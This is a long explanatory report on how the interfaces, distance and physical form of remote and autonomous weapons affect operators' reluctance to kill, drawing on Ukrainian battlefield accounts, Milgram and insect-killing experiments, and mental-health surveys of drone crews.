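# How the interface and physical form of autonomous weapons affect operators' moral restraint

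## The question, the terms and what counts as evidence

Remote and autonomous weapons let people attack from where the enemy cannot easily reach them. The person who fires usually sees the target on a screen, may have software that helps find it or aim, and acts through a machine such as a small quadcopter, a gun on wheels or a human-shaped robot. Psychologists, ethicists and military researchers disagree about how such equipment affects moral restraint, meaning a person's reluctance to kill. Some expect a screen to make killing easier, while others expect it to make killing harder because modern cameras show the victim in close detail. The dispute matters in practice because governments discussing limits on autonomous weapons broadly agree that people must keep some control over them (Puscas, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2022), and that control is of little use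 if the equipment makes the person in control unlikely to refuse an attack.

### One shot, from sensor to weapon

In the summer of 2025, one armed robot held a road junction on the Ukrainian front for 45 days. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps described the arrangement in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Drones watched the approaches and sent back what they saw in real time. Once someone had confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 kilometres from the robot received a signal and fired its machine gun. The spokesperson said no Ukrainian died in the defence. The account gives no figure for Russian dead and mentions no occasion on which the operator held fire, so it is evidence of the steps that lead to a shot, but not of how readily operators fire.

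Because of the distance, the attackers cannot shoot the operator, and the operator can see and hear them only through equipment. This equipment is the interface, which consists of the screens, controls, messages and alerts that an operator uses to see a target and act on it. The interface provides a picture with a particular camera angle and sharpness, and it relays a colleague's word that the threat is real.

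Software is also part of this chain. According to Army Recognition, the robot's fire-control system steadies the gun, tracks a target that the operator has designated and calculates the aim, but the operator decides whether to open fire. Its maker, DevDroid, has also trained a recognition system on combat footage. UNITED24 Media reported that one mode alerts the operator to any movement in the picture and another picks out people. The corps' account does not show that the crew at the junction had this upgrade. An operator alerted to movement would still have to work out what moved, whereas one alerted to a person may feel that the identification is half done, although the software has not established whether the person is a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

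The effect of a machine's physical form is easy to overrate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts how three Russian soldiers surrendered to a related model in January 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), however, a training chief from a Ukrainian reconnaissance battalion described Russians who simply heard a machine gun nearby and gave up. A robot-platoon commander from the same battalion, interviewed in 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026), also attributed the psychological effect to a heavy machine gun firing from a distance, and added that Ukrainian scouts stood close enough to talk to the enemy. These accounts concern the people facing the weapon. Whether its form affects the operator is a separate question, and researchers use two terms to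 discuss it. Embodiment is a machine's physical form, as opposed to a voice, text or picture on a screen. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to a machine, or a design that invites it.

### Who selects the target

In this report, an operator is anyone who pilots a weapon, aims it, approves its target or can stop it. The definition is broad because few of these weapons are operated by one person. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the team behind a single strike by a first-person-view (FPV) drone at three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. An FPV drone is a small aircraft that its pilot flies using a headset or screen that shows the view from its camera, often up to the moment of impact.

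In the glossary of its directive on autonomy, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2023) sorts weapons by what the operator still does. A platform is remotely operated when someone who is not on board actively controls it. Predator and Reaper drones, whose crews may sit thousands of kilometres away, are the best-known remotely piloted aircraft, and the robot at the junction is their equivalent on the ground. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find candidates, draw the operator's attention to them and rank those already selected. "Software-advised" is a plainer name for such weapons when the software advises on whom or what to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the directive, it is still autonomous if an operator can watch and override it, as long as it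 does not need the operator's input.

The moment at which a person can refuse depends on the kind of weapon. The pilot of a remotely piloted weapon can decline to fire at a particular human being. A person advised by software can reject its proposal, but finding a reason to do so requires looking beyond the proposal. With an autonomous weapon, a person must refuse either at activation, before anyone knows who the victim will be, or in the time available for a supervisor to override it.

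People use these terms much more loosely than the definitions suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and a writer for Just Security complains that people routinely conflate even the official American categories. Euromaidan Press, for example, called the junction robot an "autonomous system", though a soldier 10 kilometres away was firing it. Sources also disagree about advisory software. On Puscas's reading, a system that detects a target and leaves the decision to a person is not autonomous in itself. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile, wherever that software can select and engage targets without further human action. The question is still open, because a presidential memorandum of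 June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

It is hard to establish how many truly autonomous weapons have killed anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, around mid-2024, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. CSIS states in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that most armed ground robots still depend on a constant link to a human operator.

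### Four predictions

The oldest expectation is that distance weakens an attacker's inhibition against killing. On this view, attackers feel less sympathy and guilt when they cannot see, hear or touch the victim, so they kill more readily.

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement offers a mechanism for this expectation. People ordinarily refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can selectively suspend that self-condemnation without changing their moral standards. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) applies eight mechanisms of disengagement to drones. People can justify the act by its cause, compare it with something worse, or describe it with a euphemism (the file on a suspected terrorist is a "baseball card", a successful strike a "jackpot"). They can shift responsibility up the chain of command or spread it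 across a group until nobody feels responsible. They can play down the harm, dehumanise the victims, or blame them. An interface bears most directly on harm and responsibility, since a display can hide the effects of a strike and a crew can divide the act into small tasks.

Bandura's evidence about the crews is thin. He concedes that secrecy left little information on pilots' attitudes, and argues from their conduct that people who kill on shift and then drive home to their families must be switching their moral control off and on. But a pilot who thinks the killing is justified may not need to switch it off. Bandura would count that justification as disengagement too, which makes his theory difficult to refute by watching how people behave.

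A competing claim is that close video restores the inhibition that distance is expected to weaken. Lee (2017) argued in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, a reply to Bandura, that the high-definition picture draws crews further into events. He had spent eight months doing field research with British Reaper crews, observing missile strikes as they happened and interviewing 72 members of that community. One pilot told him he had watched a man for weeks, learned when he ate and seen him play with his children, then kept watching after the strike as the family received the body. Bandura had also written that operators see the carnage in gruesome detail. In a further letter, *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017) held that both processes happen together, with people engaging their morality in the mission while disengaging it from the killing that the mission requires. The pilot's story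 does not settle the matter, because he was deeply involved with the target and the strike still went ahead.

Defenders of remote weapons make a different argument, that safety makes restraint easier. An infantryman at that junction who waits to make sure may die, whereas an operator 10 kilometres back risks only a machine. An operator who does not fear for their life can look again, ask a colleague, or let the target go. The closest support is Lee's finding that British crews regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians. Those crews worked under a rule of zero civilian casualties, so the rule may explain the refusals just as well as their safety does. Safety does not remove all urgency either, because after some refusals the crews had to watch friendly soldiers stay under sniper fire.

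The last prediction is that people may feel less responsible when they use a machine that seems to be an agent, meaning that it appears to perceive, judge or advise. Bandura described people shifting responsibility to superiors, and this prediction extends his idea to software and robots. Three ideas recur in research on this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects, and it may fade when a machine does part of the work. The engineer Mary Cummings coined "moral buffer" for an interface that lets people distance themselves ethically from the harm they cause. A more humanlike machine might strengthen these effects, or it might remind its user that a moral choice is at hand, and which of these happens is an empirical question.

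All four predictions could be true at once. Distance and video may have opposite effects on the same pilot. A Reaper crew differs from a rifle squad in its distance, its picture of the target, its safety and its working hours, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate any one cause. To separate the effects of distance and video, researchers would have to change one while holding the other constant.

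### Restraint, distress and accountability

People show restraint before or during an attack by refusing, delaying, checking or calling it off. In a well-known example from the fighting around Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench, with two comrades dead beside him, raised his hands to a Ukrainian drone. The drone company's commander, Yuriy Fedorenko, said in Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023) that a copter carrying a warhead was above the man, who was 30 seconds from death. The pilot dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender. The pilot told the Wall Street Journal that he "still felt sorry for him", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. CNN had seen only an edited video set to music. Close video seems to have encouraged restraint here, as its proponents expect, though the armed copter flew on to complete its mission.

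Distress comes afterwards and includes moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* treats moral injury as a ground for ethical judgement in its own right, since killing may injure the killer. Writers on drones often take such suffering as proof that crews have kept their scruples. Lee reads operators' trauma as a sign of moral engagement, which it may be, but operators can be morally engaged without holding back.

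In a hypothetical case, one sensor operator, the crew member who guides the missile, steers it onto a house when told to, asks no questions, sees children carried out of the rubble and sleeps badly for a year. Another notices children in the yard and speaks up, the crew abandons the strike, and she sleeps well. A health questionnaire would record the first operator as deeply affected and the second as fine, though only the second showed restraint. She is calm because she has less to regret, not because she is indifferent.

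In real cases, restraint can itself cause distress, as it did for the British crews who held fire and then watched their own side come under attack. Some distress has little to do with killing. Duque's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* summarises a review that lists disrupted sleep, long hours and the contempt of other airmen alongside guilt and the speed with which crews pass from watching to striking. Some killing also causes little distress. According to Bandura, pilots were not distraught over combatants whose deaths they thought justified.

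Accountability means that a commander, an investigator or a court can require someone to explain a strike and bear the consequences. It need not match what that person feels. A pilot may feel guilty about a lawful strike that nobody will ever question, or face a tribunal while feeling blameless. Lee explains that the pilot of a British Reaper makes the final decision to shoot, although others must first authorise the strike. At Bakhmut, it was less clear who decided. The pilot said that he had chosen to spare the soldier, while Fedorenko told CNN only that "it was decided", as 1News (2023) reported. Some lawyers and philosophers fear that autonomous weapons could create a responsibility gap, in which a machine kills wrongly and nobody can fairly be held accountable.

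### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best test of causation. A researcher can change one thing, such as the distance to a victim or the advice on a screen, randomly assign people to each version and count how many go ahead. But experiments are less realistic than combat because researchers cannot let participants kill anyone. Participants perform a substitute act instead, and may guess that nobody will be harmed. A small effect in such a setting may be larger in combat, or may disappear under orders, training and fatigue.

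Health surveys cover real crews, sometimes in large numbers, and researchers can compare their rates of distress with those of other airmen. Researchers can also learn who is distressed and, with good questions, what correlates with that distress. The surveys do not measure how often crew members refused to fire unless researchers ask about it. They can easily miss people who have left the service, and crew members who fear for their careers may understate their symptoms.

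Operators can describe in interviews the shots they did not take, which hardly any other source records. But they speak from memory, with reasons to present themselves well, and usually with a military's permission. Even Lee, who had unusual access, called his results initial observations.

Strike investigations provide the most detailed evidence. Where recordings survive, investigators can compare what the crew saw with what they said to each other, minute by minute, and find when they dropped a doubt. But investigators are called in when a strike has gone wrong. Attacks that a doubtful operator stopped are not investigated, so these reports can show how restraint fails but not how often. Footage released by armies has the opposite bias because they choose what flatters them, as the music on the Bakhmut video suggests.

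Nearly all of this evidence comes from remotely piloted weapons and simulated tasks. Weapons that choose their own targets may stay hard to study even as they spread. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone that cuts its link before attacking may leave neither an operator's log nor a video feed. An investigator would then have little evidence except the order to launch.

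## Killing at a distance in the laboratory

### Grossman's claim and Marshall's figures

Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, did much to popularize the idea that distance makes killing easier. In his book *On Killing*, he argued that most people strongly resist killing another person, but that several factors can overcome this resistance, including distance from the victim. In excerpts on the blog Isegoria, he argued that distance on a battlefield works in the same way as the barrier that the psychologist Stanley Milgram placed between his participants and the person they thought they were shocking.

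Grossman's main historical evidence that soldiers resist killing came from S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian of the Second World War. Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 20 percent of soldiers fired their weapons in combat, and Grossman concluded that most of the others could not bring themselves to kill.

Historians have good reasons to distrust the number. Roger Spiller, who examined Marshall's field notes in the 1980s, found no sign of the counting needed to produce such a percentage. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, tested the claim on the Canadian army, which fought the same enemy in the same theatres with similar equipment. Canadian infantry officers had filled in questionnaires within a few weeks of leaving combat. According to Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie*, a review of Engen's book on the subject, Engen read 161 of these forms and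 found no officer who complained of too little firing. The officers worried more that their men fired too much. They might have missed a few men who didn't fire, but they could hardly have missed it if four out of five didn't.

Engen also doubts the biology. In *Killing for Their Country*, Engen (2023) argued that scientists cannot consistently demonstrate an innate resistance to killing, though he accepts that not everyone can or will kill. This leaves a weaker version of Grossman's premise, that some people hold back, and nobody knows how many. Even if Marshall had counted carefully, his percentage would not have supported the claim about distance, because it is a single figure for infantry and does not compare killing at close range with killing from far away. Soldiers also hold their fire because they see no target or do not want to reveal their position. Evidence that distance weakens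 restraint has to come from studies that vary distance.

### Milgram's four distances

Milgram ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University. He told members of the public that they were helping with research on punishment and memory. Each participant acted as a "teacher" and had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to a switch marked 450 volts. An experimenter told the teacher to go on. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

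In the first four versions of his experiment, Milgram brought the learner progressively closer to the participant. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against the handwritten data sheets in Yale's archive. Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, also describes what the learner did when his voice could not be heard.

| Where the learner was | What reached the participant | Went to 450 volts |
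|---|---|---|
| Next room | Pounding on the wall at 300 volts, then silence | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room | Cries and spoken protests | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room, close by | Sight and sound of the learner | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, in contact | The same, while holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Obedience fell by more than half from the first row to the last, but other things changed along with distance. The participant first heard the learner, then also saw him, and finally had to use physical force on him. Once they shared a room, the learner could also see the participant, which may have shamed the participant into stopping. Hearing the protests made almost no difference, since 26 people went to the end without them and 25 with them. No version let the participant see the learner only on a screen, as a drone crew sees its targets.

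The table has other problems as a measure of the effect of distance. Milgram ran the versions one after another and did not assign people to them at random. Tape recordings show the experimenter going beyond his scripted prompts, and Milgram's notes suggest that participants found some versions hard to believe. Doubt may well have varied with distance. A participant who heard screams through a wall could suspect a recording and continue for that reason rather than out of callousness.

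Haslam and colleagues tried to separate the influences by pooling 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants. People were less likely to continue when they were closer to the learner, even after the researchers allowed for the other differences they could code. Some of those other differences also had large effects. When another person pressed the switch and the participant only read out the questions, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When the experimenter left the room, 9 of 40 did. When participants chose the voltage themselves and nobody told them to continue, only one in 40 went to the maximum, although the learner was in the next room as usual.

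Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, later ran the randomised comparison that Milgram had not. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes how they assigned 160 people to four arrangements, with the learner either in the participant's room or outside it, and the experimenter likewise. For ethical reasons they stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 people obeyed every instruction, against 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 obeyed, against 59 of 80 when he was not. (The two pairs of figures should add up to the same total and differ by one person, so one of them contains a small error.)

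This is better evidence than Milgram's that a victim's presence encourages restraint, although the effect is smaller and most people obeyed in every arrangement. It also complicates Grossman's use of Milgram, because obedience was highest when the participant sat beside the experimenter and away from the learner. An operator who works next to a commander is in much the same position. One who works alone is far from both the victim and the person giving orders, and the first distance tends to increase obedience while the second tends to reduce it.

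Dolinski and Grzyb explain the pattern as a conflict between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter. Other psychologists emphasize the awkwardness of defying someone face to face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience*, a paper on a later experiment from the same university, cites a calculation that supports this view. In versions of Milgram's experiment where people could stop without a direct clash, an average of about 11 percent went to the end, compared with 55 percent in versions where they could not. If awkwardness is the main cause, giving operators a quiet, routine way to decline an attack might encourage restraint more than giving them a better picture of the target.

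### The ladybug machine

Milgram's participants thought they were hurting someone, but they were not asked to kill. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues designed an experiment in which participants were asked to kill ladybugs. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they told 317 undergraduates that they were testing a machine for killing insects. The machine was a convincing fake, a black box with a conveyor belt, and a research assistant demonstrated how it supposedly ground up ladybugs. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two, and that they could kill them all. The researchers chose ladybugs because people tend to find them cute or lucky.

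One group sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from elsewhere, watching and listening over video-call software. Half of these remote participants believed the machine was nearby, and the other half believed it was across the country in Virginia. Pacific Standard says the first half thought it was in the same building, while CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the university's own account, says only that they thought it was elsewhere in California. Participants in both groups worked the conveyor by remote control, so the people in the room did nothing more violent with their hands than the people outside it.

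Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than students who worked by video. The remote students were in two groups, which had the same picture, sound and controls and differed only in where they believed the insects were. Those who thought the machine was in Virginia did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was close. Both remote groups had a screen between themselves and the act, which the first group did not. Rutchick's team therefore attributed the effect more to psychological remoteness, the feeling of being removed from what one is doing, than to physical distance.

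The inference is reasonable but not certain. Failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that none exists, and a student absorbed in a video window may never have thought about Virginia. If the result does carry over to weapons, the important step would be moving an operator from a trench to a screen. It should matter little whether the operator then sits 10 kilometres from the target, like the soldier who fired the robot at the Ukrainian junction, or on another continent.

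The size and reliability of the effect became less clear in February 2026, when *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) reported a repeat of the experiment, using the same procedure, by a team that included Rutchick. The team analysed 205 students, after excluding ten who did not believe they were killing anything. Students beside the machine killed an average of 6.4 of the ten ladybugs, including the compulsory two, and students connected by video killed 7.0. The difference was not statistically significant. Its standardised size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.18, meaning that the gap between the averages was less than a fifth of the typical spread among individuals. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.46, so the data fit a moderate effect, no effect or a slight one in the opposite direction. The team had recruited enough people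 to detect an effect of about 0.40, but detecting one of 0.18 with the same reliability would take close to a thousand.

The remote students did report less negative emotion, averaging 5.1 on a nine-point scale, against 5.9 for students beside the machine (*d* = 0.42). The 2017 experiment had produced the reverse pattern, with a significant difference in killing but not in emotion. Both differences pointed the same way in both experiments, and when the researchers combined the data they found no significant conflict between the experiments. Still, the effect is a weak basis for predicting what people will do, because it was significant for behaviour only in the first experiment and for emotion only in the second.

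Katz and colleagues propose that remoteness reduces distress, which leads to more killing. A statistical model of their data fits this sequence, but the students rated their feelings only after they had finished. Someone who has just killed ten ladybugs has a motive to say that it was not very upsetting. The researchers acknowledge that the order of events is unclear.

They also asked why a screen might have this effect. Remote students reported feeling farther from the insects and the machine, but did not rate the experience as significantly less vivid or less real. This casts some doubt on the view that a good enough picture restores inhibition, because the killing seemed about as real on the screen but was still less upsetting. However, a ladybug gives a viewer very little to recognise, and a sharper picture of one would not reveal a family or daily routine, as footage of a person might.

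Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues (2017), from the same laboratory, tested participants' memories of another insect-killing experiment several weeks later. Participants recalled killing fewer insects than they had, and feeling more troubled than they had said at the time. Operators will overstate both their restraint and their distress in interviews if their memories shift in the same direction.

### After the first kill

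Rutchick's team counted how many insects each student killed in one session. Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff asked whether one round of killing makes the next easier. *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes how they left 50 students alone, one at a time, with 21 woodlice and a modified coffee grinder. Each student had 12 seconds to drop in as many as they wanted, then another 12 seconds after a short break. Half believed that the woodlice were dying, while the rest knew that a blocked funnel kept them safe.

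Students who believed the killing was real put in an average of 4.6 woodlice in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew it was a simulation put in about 5.5 both times, so practice does not explain the increase. Martens and Kosloff suggest that people justify a killing afterwards and become desensitised to it, perhaps because killing cannot be undone. In earlier work, participants who were told to kill more insects at first later chose to kill more.

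"Escalation" may be too strong a word for this result. The students who thought they were killing began almost one insect below the simulation group and ended level with it. They seem to have lost an initial hesitation, and two rounds are too few to tell whether they would have exceeded the simulation group. Losing that hesitation would still be serious for an operator, who might then scrutinize the first strike of a shift more than the fifth. But every student fed the machine by hand, so the experiment does not show whether killing through a screen reduces hesitation any faster.

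How people think about the victim also matters. In doctoral experiments at the University of Alberta, Webber (2014) found that participants killed more bugs, and felt less guilty, after descriptions that denied the bugs human qualities than after descriptions that gave them some. An interface supplies descriptions as well as pictures, so its wording could affect operators' restraint even when the camera and the distance stay the same.

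### Video, force and point of view

There is some evidence that a video link changes how people treat someone else's pain in decisions that don't involve killing. In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) had people advise a young woman, played by an actor, on her medical treatment, either across a table or by video. (This Lee is not the researcher who observed British Reaper crews.) She asked whether to choose a painless treatment with a 20 to 25 percent chance that her condition would return, or a painful one that would almost certainly cure it. She also asked about a drug that would probably extend her relief from an allergy but might shorten it.

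Video made no overall difference to the advice, and an effect appeared only when the researchers divided participants by how they saw themselves. Among those who defined themselves more through their relationships, 44 percent recommended the painful treatment face to face and 91 percent did so by video. For the risky drug, the figures were 66 percent face to face and 100 percent by video. The medium had no significant effect on either choice among participants who defined themselves more by their own qualities.

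The result is suggestive, but the sample was small. The researchers excluded 28 of the 74 participants for suspecting the actor or failing an attention check, which left 46 people in four groups of roughly a dozen. They also classed recommending a painful cure as dehumanising, though it may be good advice. Participants on video reported putting more effort into the woman's problem, and they did not rate her as less human. At most, the experiment suggests that screens affect some people and not others. If so, a group average, such as the one in the ladybug experiment, could hide a large effect on a minority.

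Moral psychologists have another explanation for why hands-on killing feels worse. In the trolley problem, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Most people accept doing this with a switch but object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Joshua Greene and colleagues argued in 2009 that the difference depends on personal force, which the killer's own muscles apply to the victim. People objected about as much to pushing the man with a pole as with bare hands, and much less to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch, even when the person at the switch stood close to him. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues studied actions instead of judgments. Volunteers who performed pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter, had a stronger bodily stress response than when they watched someone else do the same thing. They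 knew that nobody would be hurt, so the action itself seems to have disturbed them.

On this account, a trigger or a joystick removes much of the aversion whatever the distance, and a drone pilot has little more aversion to overcome than a rifleman. Newer work gives distance a larger role. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports two studies by Federica Alfeo and colleagues that used computer scenes modelled on the footbridge dilemma. In the first, 261 people were less willing to sacrifice one person for five when doing so meant closer contact. The options were pushing, shooting and pulling a lever, which differ in force as well as distance. In the second, 46 people always pulled a lever and only the visual distance to the victim changed, and they were still less willing when he looked close. *The closer you are, the more it hurts* (Alfeo,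 Curci and Lanciano, 2026) adds that small differences in apparent distance did not matter.

The second study is relevant to interface design because a camera can change how far away a person seems without moving anyone. But its participants faced a hypothetical choice in which sparing one person meant that five others would die. Greater reluctance to sacrifice the one person is restraint as the term is used here, but it is not obviously the better decision.

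In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) used a setup more like a weapon's display. They recorded the brain activity of 30 volunteers as soldiers and civilians appeared in a virtual desert, either about two metres away at eye level or farther off and seen from above. Half of the volunteers had to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians. The other half saw the same figures but only had to spot the soldiers. The close view produced signs of greater attention and arousal than the distant one among volunteers who had to shoot, but not among those who only had to spot the soldiers.

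The view did not change the volunteers' behaviour. They fired after an average of 546 milliseconds in the close view and 552 in the overhead view, and made mistakes in fewer than 4 percent of trials in either. The researchers had also expected a brain signal associated with conflicting impulses to differ more between the views in the shooting task, but it did not. They interpret the arousal as moral engagement, but an enemy two metres away is also more alarming. The instructions told volunteers whom to shoot and gave them one second to do it, so they had little opportunity for the kind of doubt that might stop a strike.

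### From students to soldiers

The ladybug experiment isolates a screen's effect more cleanly than any comparison of soldiers could, but the students' choice had little in common with a military one. They had no particular reason to kill a third insect, and only their own feelings as a reason to spare it. A soldier usually has orders, rules of engagement and comrades who may die if he waits. British Reaper crews had a rule of zero civilian casualties, so a small shift in feeling may never have affected whether they fired. Such a shift would be more likely to matter where the rules are loose, or where the crew must judge for itself whether a blurred figure is carrying a rifle or a spade.

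The experiments also made a different comparison from the one armies face. Rutchick's "close" students sat two feet from the machine, and Milgram's closest participants held the learner's hand, but hardly any modern soldier kills at that range. The alternative to a drone strike is more often an artillery shell, or a bomb from a jet whose pilot sees little of the people below. A Reaper's camera gives its operator a closer view of the victim than either. Drones could therefore weaken restraint in someone who would otherwise have been a rifleman and strengthen it in someone who would otherwise have been a gunner. None of these experiments tested the second possibility.

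Military training might change the result. Katz and colleagues note that armies often try to make recruits feel remote from the act of killing. Soldiers who have already learned this may have little inhibition left, so a screen would affect them less than it affects 19-year-old students. Soldiers also learn to identify targets and refuse unlawful orders, which might make them less susceptible to the effect. Katz and colleagues warn against assuming that the psychology of killing insects with a machine in an experiment matches that of killing in war.

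Long surveillance is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. The experiments last minutes, while a drone crew may follow one person for weeks, and Katz and colleagues suggest that this could change how an operator sees an enemy. The closest laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which participants already had some connection to the learner. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, and only 3 of 20 people went to 450 volts, although a wall still separated them. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) tested a much weaker bond. Of the participants who had first taught the learner his material, 9 of 40 refused, compared with 4 of 40 who had only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant, though the experimenter had to prompt the teachers more often. Neither experiment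 reproduced the one-sided familiarity of a pilot who has watched a man play with his children.

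## Predator and Reaper crews: distress after killing by video

Nearly 9,500 people served in the US Air Force's drone crews between 2003 and 2018. Their job can include watching someone for weeks and then killing him. Military psychologists have surveyed these crews repeatedly, mainly to learn whether the work makes them ill. A few interviewers have also asked about shots the crews did not take.

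### From the watch to the drive home

A crew usually has three members. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, the sensor operator works the cameras and guides the missile with a laser, and a mission intelligence coordinator handles information from outside. American sensor operators often join straight from high school, some at 17, according to *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*. The crew works in a ground control station. British crews are based either in Nevada or at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire.

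Most of the job is watching, and it goes on around the clock. Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, led much of the American research on how crews cope with it. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 survey in which 82 percent of crew members worked evening or night shifts and 39 percent worked more than 50 hours a week. Many switched between day and night shifts every month or two. British crews were supposed to work six days and then have three off, but the pattern rarely held.

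Lee's *The Distance Paradox* describes the routine of British crews, based on 90 interviews with serving crew, former crew and their partners. Pilots may fire only once for every five or six times they start the authorisation process. In July 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight, then said, "My heart's beating out of my chest!" Staff in the squadron's operations room, at an air headquarters in Qatar and in intelligence agencies can watch such a strike live, and the squadron may replay it at the next morning's briefing.

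After a strike, a jet pilot would leave, but a Reaper can circle for hours while its crew assesses the damage, and the crew may even watch the funeral. One mission intelligence coordinator's first strike hit a Taliban vehicle full of explosives and also killed several civilians. He and his crew kept the camera on the scene while people removed the dead.

Crews drive home after their shifts, so they can move between civilian life and war within a day. One British sensor operator spent three days canoeing and abseiling with children from his local school, and 18 hours after getting back he watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. Going home can also isolate people. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed 111 American pilots and sensor operators who had killed with them. One had driven home alone in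 acute distress after his first kill, and Campo thought his commanders should have stopped him. In squadrons that usually socialised after a strike, 15 percent of interviewees reported a negative emotional reaction to their first strike, compared with 36 percent elsewhere. Socialising may have helped, but those squadrons may also have had better leaders or more experienced crews.

### What the surveys counted

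Most of the surveys screen for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person who has lived through or witnessed a traumatic event keeps reliving it, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge for at least a month. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used a 17-item checklist, the PCL-M. Respondents rated how much each symptom had bothered them over the past month, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Of 1,084 crew members, 47 matched the pattern for PTSD by rating at least one symptom of reliving, three of avoidance and two of arousal as moderate or worse.

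A later survey led by Chappelle, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), included only people who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time through their equipment. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (2019), by British researchers, covered a broader range of topics, including mental health, drinking and the ability to function.

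Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, medical researchers at the Pentagon, searched health records instead. Their 2013 study, summarised in *Drone Personnel* (2017), counted mental health diagnoses and counselling among 709 American drone pilots from 2003 to 2011. UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots* reported that the drone pilots' rate was about 60 percent higher than that of pilots of conventional aircraft, but that the difference disappeared after Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems.

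| Study | Sample | Instrument | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber (2013), in *Drone Personnel* | 709 US drone pilots | Medical records, 2003–2011 | About 1 in 12 had a diagnosis or counselling | Conventional pilots: no significant difference after adjustment |
| Chappelle and colleagues (2014) | 1,084 US crew | PCL-M checklist, online | 4.3% matched the PTSD symptom pattern | Troops back from deployment: 10–18% in other studies |
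| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) | 715 US crew exposed to a traumatic event | PCL-5, a newer checklist, online | 6.15% met the PTSD symptom criteria | Crew with different exposures and hours |
| *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (2019) | UK crew | Mental health questionnaires | No probable PTSD; 30% had milder symptoms | Other UK military groups: no higher risk |

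The table's PTSD rates, 4.3 percent in 2014 and 6.15 percent five years later, are not directly comparable. The later survey left out everyone who had not seen a traumatic event, and its 6.15 percent amounts to 44 people. Adding 285 colleagues who had seen no such event and had no symptoms would have lowered the rate to 4.4 percent, almost the same as in 2014. The checklist and psychiatry's definition of the disorder had also changed.

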